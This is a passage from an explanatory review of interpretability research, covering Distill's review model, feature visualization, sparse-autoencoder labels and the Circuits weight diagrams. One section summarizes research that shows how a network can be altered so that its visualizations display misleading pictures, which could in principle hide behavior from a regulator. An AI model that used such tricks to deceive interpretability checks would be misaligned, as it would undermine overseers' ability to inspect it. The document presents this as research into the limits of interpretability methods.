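Distill kept every article on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and track changes to it. Reviewers posted their comments there, and the editors made the comments public when they published the article. Readers can still see the early drafts of Goh's article and the exchange with its reviewers. If an article wasn't published, its authors could decide whether to release the reviews, so the public record mostly covers published articles.

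Review continued after publication. Readers could raise problems or send corrections, and if an author ignored a serious objection, the editors could display it in the margin of the article.

Several articles also linked their figures to notebooks, which are web pages with code that people can run and edit without installing anything. A reader could recreate a figure, change it and sometimes try a new experiment within minutes. Distill's editors called this "active reproducibility", because it made checking a result not just possible but convenient. Notebooks come closer than sliders to what Victor wanted, since readers can change the calculation itself and not just the settings the author exposed.

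By August 2018, more than 6,000 readers had opened a notebook, about 3% of those who viewed articles that linked to one. That is probably far more people than would have set up the code on their own computers. The editors did not say how many of these readers changed anything.

### Discussion articles

In 2019 Distill tried a new kind of review on a paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that had appeared elsewhere. The paper was about adversarial examples, which are images with changes too slight for people to notice that cause a network to misclassify them. Ilyas's team altered images in this way and labeled each one with the wrong category the network assigned to it. The images looked mislabeled to people, but new networks trained on them could still classify ordinary images. The team concluded that the changes contained patterns that help predict an image's category, even though people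 cannot see them.

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) describes how Distill invited other researchers to comment and published six comments with the team's replies. Goh and another researcher, Preetum Nakkiran, were skeptical at first, but each independently reimplemented the mislabeling experiment, and it worked. Goh also checked whether traces of ordinary, visible features in the altered images could explain the result. These traces contributed slightly in one version of the experiment, and Goh found no sign of them in the other.

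Nakkiran then constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are simply flaws in a network. Ilyas's team agreed. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they wrote that they had not meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that they come purely from the training data, and they promised to say so in the paper. But the paper's clear and memorable title, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, claimed more than they wanted to defend, and it is hard to blame readers for taking the first of these claims as the paper's message.

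The editors were struck by how much work respondents put in. Some spent weeks replicating results and running new experiments, far more than most reviewers do. They had good reason to make the effort, because they were writing signed publications about a paper that everyone in their area was discussing. Few papers attract that much interest, which limits the format.

### Readers, citations and editors' hours

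By August 2018, Distill had published 12 papers and had over a million unique readers. The papers averaged 23 citations, which would have put Distill in the top 2% of journals on that measure. The editors called the comparison somewhat unfair, because a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only papers with impact. With just 12 papers, one or two highly cited ones could also account for much of the average. The readership and citation figures also don't measure whether readers understood the papers.

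The editors were volunteers, and helping an author could take them 20 to 80 hours per article. Olah and Carter's arithmetic suggests that this was worthwhile. A million readers spread evenly over 12 papers would be about 83,000 per paper, so 80 hours of editing would save as much time as it took if it saved each reader 3.5 seconds. If only 3% of them read seriously, it would need to save each of those 2,500 people about two minutes.

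But Distill gave readers this benefit by moving much of the interpretive labor from authors to editors. The editors did this work in their spare time and had no more to gain from it than the authors did.

### The criticism of editors' own articles

In June 2018, the publishing executive Kent Anderson asked in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* whether Distill was really a Google house journal. Of the 26 author credits he counted, Google employees had 21 and Distill editors had 12. Of those 12, Olah had six, Carter had five, and the last belonged to a researcher who became an editor two months after his paper came out. Google also owned Distill's web domain. Carter and Olah had called Distill an independent organization, but Anderson could find no record of one and got no answer from the editors. He mainly argued that a journal must be independent of its authors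 to evaluate their work fairly.

A reply on the blog downes.ca dismissed The Scholarly Kitchen as largely an advocate for publishing companies and said that people already took Distill seriously. Even if they did, Distill could still have had a conflict of interest, since three of the five articles that ML Anthology lists for 2017 had an editor as an author.

Distill's rules barred editors from handling their own articles. From August 2018 the journal also had a formal procedure for appointing an outside researcher as acting editor when there was a conflict of interest. This helped, although the editors admitted that they would inevitably know some authors in such a small field.

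The editors replied more fully in their closing statement, Distill (2021). They said that few people want to write this kind of article, and that they were among those few. Each of their articles had taken immense effort, and they suspected that satisfied readers who stayed silent outnumbered the critics. They had held back several of their own articles to avoid criticism, though they thought readers would have valued them. They concluded that if publishing useful work in a journal made it look corrupt, a journal was probably the wrong structure.

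This is a fair defense of the articles, but it does not answer Anderson's point, because readers can be happy with an article that a more independent reviewer would have corrected.

### Why the editors stopped

Distill announced a one-year hiatus in July 2021 and later made it indefinite. The editors no longer believed in the idea behind the journal. They had found that open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and that publication in Distill didn't sway conservative ones. They had also come to think that the main obstacle for authors was the effort and the rare combination of scientific and design skills that the articles required, rather than the lack of a venue.

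The editors gave no data for this. But they had spent five years on the journal and had good reason to want the original theory to be true, so their testimony is some evidence against it.

Distill's editors also found that they could not both mentor authors and judge their articles. An editor might spend weeks improving an article, become its champion, and then have to decide whether to reject it. Sometimes editors did enough work to count as co-authors, and authors offered to list them. Accepting would have been fair to the editor but would have created a conflict of interest and added to the number of articles by editors. The help also often came too late, after the author had settled the article's basic design.

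In 2018 the editors had tried to solve the problem by dropping the promise of mentorship and judging articles as submitted. By 2021 several volunteers had burned out, which the editors attributed partly to their conflicting goals and partly to standards they could not keep up. They had often spent 50 hours or more improving an early article, about as much work as writing a short article of their own. As they tired, reviews became slow and ordinary. The editors worried that a half-hearted Distill would discourage others from starting something better.

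### What an author loses without independent review

The editors concluded that most authors should publish their own work. Self-publishing is fast, allows any format and does not require an article to fit a journal's scope. Collaborators from several institutions who want a neutral venue can set up a separate website for the article. Authors can also ask colleagues for comments. The editors thought this often works better than formal review, because the author has a strong reason to organize it quickly and the colleagues are trying to help someone they know.

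They acknowledged that journal review can catch errors, filter out weak papers, give junior researchers feedback and make rival groups respond to one another's criticism. Anonymous review may make decisions fairer. But they doubted that journals were the best way to get these benefits, and wanted reviewers to concentrate on important or controversial papers.

Distill's own record suggests that authors would lose something without a journal's review. Two exceptionally skilled editors worked closely on Goh's article, but an anonymous reviewer still found two errors they had missed. Colleagues who help with an explanation may come to see the subject as the author does, and they may not want to be harsh with a friend. Both are less likely with an outside reviewer. An editor can also make authors answer objections that they could ignore if they published the work themselves.

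Informal review also favors people with good connections. A researcher at a large AI company can ask several experts to read a draft, but a student elsewhere may not know any. The editors mentioned that junior researchers need feedback, but said only that journals probably don't meet this need very well.

Readers often can't tell whether anyone independent has checked a self-published article. Later discussion can make up for this if the article attracts enough attention, but one that interests only 20 specialists may get no public criticism, even if it misleads them.

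An article on a company's own website does not look as if it came from an independent journal, so Anderson's complaint about hidden ties no longer applies. But his complaint about the lack of independent evaluation applies more strongly.

For many authors, the sensible compromise is to publish the article themselves, ask at least one skeptic from outside their group to review it, and post the review and their reply alongside it. This keeps most of what was valuable in Distill's procedure without needing a journal. Authors still have to find a willing reviewer, though, and willing reviewers were always scarce.

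### Where such articles appear now

Distill's free template is still in use, though the journal has stopped publishing. ICLR has run a track for blog posts since 2022. Authors who follow the instructions in ICLR's *A more open process* start from a file that specifies the "distill" layout, and reviewers then read each anonymized post on a public web page.

The track has grown from 20 accepted posts in its first year, out of more than 60 submissions, to 49 out of 96 in 2025 (ICLR, 2025) and 58 in 2026 (ICLR, 2026). The 2026 conference also accepted 5,357 ordinary papers, so blog posts are still about 1% of the total.

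The organizers chose a lower standard of production than Distill's. In the call for posts at ICLR, they cite Distill's "100+ hours" as an example of what they want to avoid, because they prefer ideas and clear writing to elaborate graphics. This addresses the workload that wore out Distill's editors. They also forbid authors to use a post to advertise their own past publications. The rule prevents the kind of conflict that Anderson complained about, but it also prevents a team from using the track to explain a finding it has already published.

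Researchers present interactive graphics at the Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability (VISxAI), a yearly workshop that began in 2018 at IEEE VIS, a visualization conference. The eighth workshop, in 2025, had seven presentations, including an interactive guide to transformers and a tool called Patch Explorer. Fred Hohman, who co-wrote the review of interactive articles, was one of the organizers, and Wattenberg gave the closing talk. The 2026 IEEE VIS program included a ninth edition.

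*An alignment journal coming soon* (2026) takes the opposite position to Distill's closing statement. It announces a journal for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The journal's managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, say that peer review is valuable but that reviewers have too little incentive to do it. They plan to pay reviewers and credit them by name, and to use language models for some of the routine work. The journal will cover the theoretical basis of interpretability, among other topics. It had funding for its first year when it was announced.

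Reviewers would write a short guide to each accepted paper, stating its intended readers, main contribution and caveats. This could reduce what Olah and Carter called noise. The caveats would also come from someone who gains nothing by playing them down. The announced criteria are theoretical soundness and whether a paper deepens understanding, with no separate standard for prose or diagrams.

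## Pictures and example lists that show what a unit responds to

To show what single units in an image network respond to, *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), published in Distill, presents new images computed to activate a chosen unit strongly. An appendix shows such images for all of InceptionV1. Researchers had been computing such images since 2009, but the early ones were hard to read. The article collected and compared the techniques that made the images clearer, and added a few more.

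Most of the images show what a channel responds to. A channel is a group of units that apply the same weights at different places in a photograph, and researchers who study image networks usually treat it as one unit.

### Computing an image from noise

The method starts with an image of random noise. The network turns any image x into some activation a(x) of the chosen unit. The gradient ∇a(x) gives the change in that activation if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. A program changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times:

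x^(k+1) = x^k + α∇a(x^k)

This is the gradient descent from Goh's article on momentum, except that the plus sign makes the program climb instead of descend. The program adjusts the image and keeps the network's weights fixed.

On its own, this doesn't work. The image fills with fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit strongly and seem closely related to adversarial examples. Researchers therefore constrain the image. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, give the general form of the problem, which in simpler notation is:

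x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

x* is the image that maximizes the expression in brackets. R(x) penalizes images that look unnatural, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* have no explicit penalty. The program instead searches for an image that activates the unit even after small random changes, and it builds the image out of waves:

z* = argmax E[a(τ(x))], where x = F⁻¹(w·z)

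Any image is a sum of waves, with broad ones for large shapes and fine ones for detail. The list z contains the strengths of the waves, w boosts the broad ones, and F⁻¹ (the inverse Fourier transform) adds them up into an image. τ is a random change to the image, and E is the average over such changes. At each of 2,560 steps, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again.

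| Constraint | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|
| None | Noise and fine repeating patterns |
| Blurring, or a penalty on differences between neighboring pixels | Less noise, but weaker edges too |
| Random shifts, turns and resizing | Less noise, because the pattern has to survive small movements |
| Building the image from waves, with colors adjusted separately | Fewer fine patterns, and a clear picture sooner |
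| A generator trained on real images | Almost photographic, but details may come from the generator and not the unit |
| A term that pushes several images apart | Different things the unit responds to, sometimes with stray details such as eyes |

The picture therefore depends on the constraints as well as the unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledge this and arrange the methods on a scale from weak to strong constraints. Weakly constrained images look unlike anything the network normally processes. Stronger constraints make them realistic, but the images may then include things that merely tend to appear alongside what activates the unit.

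### What the pictures seemed to show

Searching a collection of photographs for the ones that activate a unit most is easier than computing an image that activates it, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that computed images have the advantage of separating causes from correlations. A computed image can contain a dog's eyes alone, while photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always include the rest of the face, so they don't show whether the unit responds to the eyes or to the rest of the face.

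Google Research's announcement of *Feature Visualization* (2017) reported that the team could now show what every neuron in a strong vision model detects, and that the network first detects edges, then builds up to textures, patterns and parts of objects.

The article gives reasons to doubt such a simple message. The first computed image for one unit showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When the team computed several images and made them differ from one another, some had no eyes and one curved upward, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a texture and color like dog fur. The article also showed a unit that responded to unrelated things, like the cat-and-car unit in *Zoom In*. It concluded that feature visualization alone would never give "a completely satisfactory understanding".

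The grid of images in the announcement showed none of this. In 2018, Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which announced a follow-up article, acknowledged another gap in the earlier work, which had not shown how the units connect to what the network does in practice.

### Tests on people

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the images help people predict a unit's behavior. Participants saw nine computed images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it as little as possible, then chose which of two photographs activates the unit more. Other trials used real photographs as examples, or no examples. Guessing would be right half the time.

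Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with computed images, and close to 50% without examples. They were also 3.7 seconds faster and more confident with photographs than with computed images. The researchers had included photographs only as a baseline and did not expect them to work better. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was about the same with photographs (91%) but fell to 72% with computed images.

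People who knew image networks did no better than laypeople. Units that Olah's team had picked as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones, which is some evidence against the criticism that published examples are unrepresentative.

The test gives photographs one advantage, because its questions are about photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network handles real images. That is fair, but participants could have matched photographs by their general appearance without knowing what in them activated the unit, which computed images were supposed to be better at showing.

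*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested that advantage. The team took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covered in a different place. One placement reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. The team ran over 12,000 trials with 323 crowdworkers and two of its own members.

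The crowdworkers were right 67% of the time with computed images, and 66% to 67% with photographs and other kinds of examples. With no examples they were right 60% of the time, perhaps because covering the main object in a photograph is often a good guess. The computed images gave people some information about causes, but no more than photographs did.

Fel and colleagues ran a similar test of their own method, MACO. MACO builds an image from waves, fixing each wave's strength at its average in real photographs and adjusting only its position (its phase), which matters most when people recognize objects. The researchers recruited 191 people and analyzed data from 174, leaving out those who did significantly worse than chance. Each person saw images from MACO, images from the 2017 method, or no images.

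In the paper's main results, the odds of a right answer were about 2 or 2.5 times as high with MACO as with no images, depending on whether a mask hid the unimportant parts. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without images would be right 75% or 79% of the time with them. The 2017 method multiplied the odds by about 1.3, which would raise 60% to 66%, but this difference from no images was not statistically significant. This result doesn't show that the older images are useless, and their estimated benefit is close to the one in the 2021 experiment.

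MACO's test was easier than earlier tests of the 2017 method, because every unit came from the network's output layer and stood for something with a name, such as broccoli or a cowboy boot. The study also had no group that saw photographs instead of MACO images, so it is unclear whether MACO images would work better. Results like these depend heavily on the test's design. In a pilot, participants without any explanatory images were right 83% of the time, and the researchers had to change where they covered the photographs used in the task.

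The largest study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks, using the earlier task of choosing between two photographs. Accuracy was about 80% when the examples were photographs, and lower in every network when they were computed images. Newer and larger networks were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

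They also made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by using photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activation instead of the most extreme ones in the collection. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were computed images. People had learned something about what activates a unit most, but much less about its ordinary behavior.

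| Study | Participants | Task | Computed images | Photographs | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 10 | Choose between two photographs | 82% | 92% | Near 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment | 23 | Same | 72% | 91% | Not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 | 323 crowdworkers | Predict the effect of covering a patch | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |
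| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | Over 1,900 | Choose between two photographs | Lower than photographs | About 80% | Not tested |

Chance is 50% in every row. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, proposes measuring an explanation by how much it improves people's predictions:

usefulness = P(correct, with explanation) − P(correct, without it)

On this measure, the computed images score about 0.32 (0.82 − 0.50) in Borowski's first experiment but only 0.07 (0.67 − 0.60) when people had to say which part of the photograph mattered.

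### A network altered to show misleading pictures

Participants in these experiments looked at pictures of networks that nobody had altered to make the pictures misleading. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone who can alter a network can make its pictures show almost anything.

In their example, one unit of InceptionV1 responds to feathers and another to donuts. The researchers added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from computed images, which are easy to recognize because they start as noise and look artificial at every step. They then added a unit that copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the donut unit otherwise. The new unit detects feathers in photographs, but its computed image shows a donut. When the researchers did this for the whole last layer, the network's accuracy at naming photographs fell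 only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another version, they made a unit's computed image show the Mona Lisa.

A company could in principle use this trick to hide something from a regulator, though the researchers say this may rarely be plausible. They were more concerned with whether something similar happens in ordinary networks. If a computed image of a cat explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same units along the way as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers, the activations for computed images and photographs of the same class were about as dissimilar as those for photographs of different classes, and they became more similar only in the last third.

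The paper also proves that knowing what activates a unit most and least doesn't generally tell you what it does in between. Suppose a unit's activation depends on one dial, and is 0 when the dial is at 0 and 1 when the dial is at 1. With the dial halfway, the activation could be 0.05 or 0.95, and either would be consistent with the same pictures of the extremes. Guessing 0.5 limits the error to half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer about whether the activation is nearer its maximum or its minimum.

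This result concerns guarantees. Pictures can still help with the units that training produces, and the experiments with people show that they sometimes do. Geirhos and colleagues still call the images useful for exploring a network but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis. They recommend combining the images with photographs, as Olah's team had. But photographs aren't a complete safeguard, because people can manipulate example lists too.

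### Later work on images

More recent methods make the computed image look more like a photograph. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses real images that activate a unit to compute a new one that produces a similar distribution of activations in earlier layers, instead of maximizing the unit's activation. It gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit, to keep out irrelevant background such as the grass around a bird. The results are easier to recognize, although complex arrangements of objects remain difficult.

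This gives up some of what made computed images attractive in 2017, because an image that has to resemble real photographs is more likely to contain things that merely accompany the cause of the unit's response. The weighting helps only if it correctly identifies what contributes to that response.

Other researchers have tried to replace the human tests with automatic measures, partly to save money. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes scores for how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and whether they contain several distinct themes, and describes user studies that compare such scores with human judgments. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units with people would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, or $3.60 per unit. At that price, testing the 30 million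 features that Anthropic found in one language model would cost over $100 million.

### Sparse autoencoders and feature pages

Gradient ascent suits images because pixel values can change by small amounts. Words are discrete, so researchers who study language models mostly use lists of example passages. They usually list examples for features instead of single neurons, since superposition can make one neuron respond to several unrelated things.

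Researchers often find the features with a sparse autoencoder. It takes the list of activations x at one token and approximates it as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction that stands for one feature, each f is that feature's activation, and b is a fixed offset. Training adjusts the directions so that the sum comes close to x while nearly all the f's are zero. Some versions penalize large activations, and others keep only the k largest. One typical setup has 64 times as many features as there are numbers in x, but only 32 can be active at once.

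Researchers have to work out what each feature means, because training doesn't name them. They collect the evidence on feature pages. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) presented a browsable collection of these pages for a one-layer transformer, including features for Arabic script and DNA sequences. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The website Neuronpedia has feature pages for open models such as GPT-2 and Gemma.

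Suppose one of these pages shows a feature whose strongest passages come from news reports and court documents, with the words "appealed", "overturned" and "appeal" highlighted. A language model reads the passages and writes the label "appeals against court rulings". A visitor to the page sees the label first and then the passages, and the two appear to agree. Some agreement is inevitable, because the label summarizes those passages.

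The label therefore needs a test on other passages. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, describes how the tests stored on Neuronpedia work for GPT-2. A scoring model receives the label and 25 passages with some words marked. The feature is active in 20 of the passages and inactive in five. For each passage the model has to say whether the marked words fit the label. Suppose it says yes to 18 of the 20 active passages and no to four of the five inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates:

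(18/20 + 4/5)/2 = (0.90 + 0.80)/2 = 0.85

A model that always output "yes" would be correct on 20 of the 25 passages, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the same as chance.

Labeling and scoring are cheap enough to do in bulk. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a redesigned scoring system called Delphi cut the cost by a factor of about 150. One language model can produce a score such as 0.85 by checking another's label, without a person having to read the page.

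### Golden Gate Claude

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's researchers also changed features to see what would happen. One of Claude 3 Sonnet's features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in photographs. To set a feature's activation to a chosen value c, the researchers add the difference along its direction:

x′ = x + (c − f)d

When Anthropic researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, the model described itself as the bridge. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk for about a day to Golden Gate Claude, a version with the feature turned up. If someone asked how to spend ten dollars, it would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

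People could easily understand the demonstration without knowing what an autoencoder is. They could also type anything they liked, so they weren't limited to examples that Anthropic had chosen. The demonstration was better evidence than a list of passages because it showed that the direction affects what the model writes.

But it was evidence about one unusually clear feature at an extreme setting. It didn't show that the label covers everything that activates the feature at ordinary strengths, or that millions of other labels are as good. Computed images have a similar weakness, since they also show what happens at an extreme.

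### Patterns that disappear with other examples

Two years before Anthropic published its first feature pages, a Google team that included Martin Wattenberg found a serious problem with example lists. Lists drawn from different sources can each suggest a convincing but different label for the same unit. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. The questions from the website Quora that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with a date, and the top sentences from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

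The team then had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron and in 14% of the random sets. But they also both found one in 82% of the sets that most activated random directions, which nobody would expect to represent anything. Across four collections of text, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

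This happens partly because BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbors, and so to have something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so a different group of neighbors ranks highest in each. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several collections.

The experiment concerned neurons and random directions, whereas sparse autoencoders look for directions that are rarely active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference matters. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on untrained copies with random weights. They then had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder and score the labels. For the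 largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced each token's list of numbers with fresh noise every time the token appeared. A random transformer keeps a consistent list for each token, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a single word, and the label "the word *bridge*" will be accurate. A high score shows that the label fits the feature, but the feature may reflect the text rather than anything the model learned.

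Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* reported that label scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and Heap and colleagues likewise found lower scores for random versions of their smaller models. They also found that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract ideas, while those in random models still mostly responded to one or a few tokens. This suggests that trained models have richer features, but the average label score can miss the difference.

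### How accurate the labels are

Chen found a different weakness, in how the test passages are made. In the stored GPT-2 tests, active passages had 1.9 marked words on average and inactive ones had 3.6. The number of marks in an inactive passage is fixed for each test. A simple rule given this number can classify a passage as inactive if it has exactly that many marks, and as active otherwise. Without using the label or the text, this rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 across 500 features, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring.

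The rule was told how many marks to look for, which may seem unfair. Another rule used only the marks visible in the test and reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. A comparison of this rule with the language models on a small set of Gemma tests was inconclusive.

The scoring models don't seem to have used this shortcut, though they could have. Neither of the two that Chen examined followed the number of marks, and the average score of the one tested without the clue stayed about the same. Chen also found no evidence that published rankings of autoencoders are wrong. But 0.838 shouldn't be read as a measure of how good the labels are, because a rule that ignores them can score higher.

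Chen addresses this by comparing each score with the score of the best rule that ignores the label, and with the score for a label taken from another feature. Chen tried this on 49 GPT-2 features, using passages cut at random places and a scoring model called Jev that predicts the activation at every token. The predictions correlated at 0.331 with the real activations when Jev was given the right label and at 0.013 with the wrong one, so the labels do carry information about their features. But that higher correlation corresponds to only about 11% of the variation in activation, so someone who has read a label still knows rather little about when the feature will be active and how strongly.

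## Diagrams of weights in the Circuits articles, and when a picture is evidence

A picture of a unit suggests what the unit responds to, but not how the network produces that response. The Circuits articles, which Distill published in 2020 and 2021, tried to explain the response by drawing the weights between units.

*Zoom In* opened the series with three claims: that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues labeled all three speculative and compared them to three claims the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah's team thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might turn out to be wrong.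 They admitted that their evidence for similarity across networks was anecdotal. They had seen a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, in several image networks.

The series, which Distill called a "thread", consisted of short articles on single circuits or small families of units. Distill also invited critical comments from experts in neighboring fields. The editors asked readers to treat the contents as "early stage exploratory research". People could suggest articles in an open chat channel. Those who had written earlier articles decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements.

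This format let researchers publish a study of ten units without first showing that it mattered for the whole network, but it also let people who already believed in the approach decide what to add. The thread's contents page lists nine articles and no separate comments. Authors did thank members of the chat channel for feedback, but later readers will find that feedback harder to use than the signed responses in Distill's discussion articles.

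### How to read the curve detector diagram

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves with a particular orientation and a radius of around 60 pixels, and together they cover nearly all orientations. They get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer.

The diagram of this circuit is a grid, with the simpler detectors along one side and the full detectors along the other, both in order of orientation. Each unit is labeled with its computed image, which shows a curve at the appropriate angle, instead of a name. The cell where two units meet shows the weights between them in a five-by-five block, because the later unit takes input from the earlier one at 25 neighboring positions in the photograph. Color distinguishes positive weights, which excite the later unit, from negative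 weights, which inhibit it.

When the two units have the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The later unit responds to a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. When the units have opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. The pattern of weights rotates with the units' orientation.

Suppose five of the 25 positions lie along the curve, and at each of them the weight is 1 for earlier detectors with the same orientation and −1 for those with the opposite orientation. All other weights are zero. If the matching detectors have an activation of 1 at all five positions, the weighted sum is 5, and so is the later unit's output. If the opposite detectors are active there instead, the sum is −5 and the unit outputs zero. A reader can see the same rule in the real diagram without reading any numbers.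 A grid of ten earlier units by ten later ones would contain 2,500 weights, and the rule would be hard to find in a list of that length.

### Problems in drawing weights

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the design problems behind such diagrams. The weights between two layers form a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal position, vertical position, earlier unit and later unit. Choosing one pair of units leaves a two-dimensional grid, but the grid means nothing to readers who don't know what the two units do. Computed images of the units solve this by acting as "automatic variable names for neurons". However, a misleading image of a unit will also mislead readers about its connections.

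The interesting connection may also be between layers that aren't adjacent. InceptionV1 often squeezes its activations through a narrow layer, whose units tend to respond to several unrelated things. Voss and colleagues skip over these layers by multiplying the weights on either side, and call the results expanded weights. The multiplication usually ignores the step in which a unit turns a negative sum into zero, and this omission can hide a real connection.

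Their example is a unit that detects boundaries between fine detail and smoothness, whichever side the detail is on. A simplified version has two intermediate units, A and B, one for each arrangement. An earlier unit that responds to fine detail excites A with a weight of 1 and inhibits B with a weight of −1. The boundary detector adds A and B, each with a weight of 1. The expanded weight is then

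1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

and the diagram shows no connection. But when A is active and B is silent, more fine detail raises the boundary detector's output, and when B is active and A is silent, more fine detail lowers it. The earlier unit matters in both cases, and the two effects cancel only on paper.

Researchers also have to leave most connections out of their diagrams. Voss and colleagues usually draw the largest weights, and say they don't know how much the many small ones matter.

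Anthropic researchers tested this way of choosing weights in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* and found that a weight's size can be a poor guide to its importance. They trained a transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as about 331 million direct weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest weight from the token "IN" to the predicted next token favored "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data, so the weight could only make predictions worse. The researchers attribute such weights to superposition. Other large weights were helpful, including the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output hardly harmed the model. A diagram of a language model's largest weights may therefore show useless connections unless researchers also measure what the weights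 do on real text.

### Checking that the units detect curves

*Zoom In* gives seven arguments that certain units detect curves. Images computed to activate the units show curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most. The units also respond to artificial curves. When someone rotates a photograph, one detector's response gradually weakens as the next one's grows. The weights leading into the units can be understood as a method of finding curves, and later units use the curve detectors to detect circles and spirals. A person can also write the circuit by hand.

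For *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata sorted over 800 photographs into four groups without seeing how strongly they activated one of the units. The groups were curves in the unit's orientation, imperfect curves, curves in a clearly different orientation, and images without a curve. Nearly every photograph that activated the unit strongly contained some kind of curve. But strong activations are rare, and the unit is usually inactive or barely active.

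The researchers therefore weighted each activation by its size, so a hundred activations of 10 count as much as two of 500. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's activity. The other 45% came from images that Cammarata had not labeled as either, which is a large share for a curve detector.

The researchers attributed the rest to labeling errors and noisy images. After looking at hundreds of photographs, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. The team then computed pictures of what had activated the unit in each photograph, and many showed subtle curves that Cammarata had missed. The explanation is plausible, but the check is partly circular. The pictures depend on the earlier units that feed the curve detector, many of which detect lines and curves themselves, so they would probably contain curves even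 if the photographs did not. A second person with no stake in the answer could have relabeled the disputed photographs.

Artificial drawings gave cleaner evidence because researchers could control exactly what the units received. Some simple curves activated a unit 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. When the team gradually rounded an angle into an arc, the response grew, so the unit wasn't just detecting lines in the right direction. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

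Cammarata devised the radial tuning curve to compare a whole family at once. It is a circular chart of how strongly each unit responds to curves at every angle. The chart has gaps at a few angles, and units that detect two orientations at once help fill them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses the same kind of chart for curve detectors in vision transformers, which have a very different design from InceptionV1. This gives some support to the claim that similar features form in different networks, at least for features as simple as curves.

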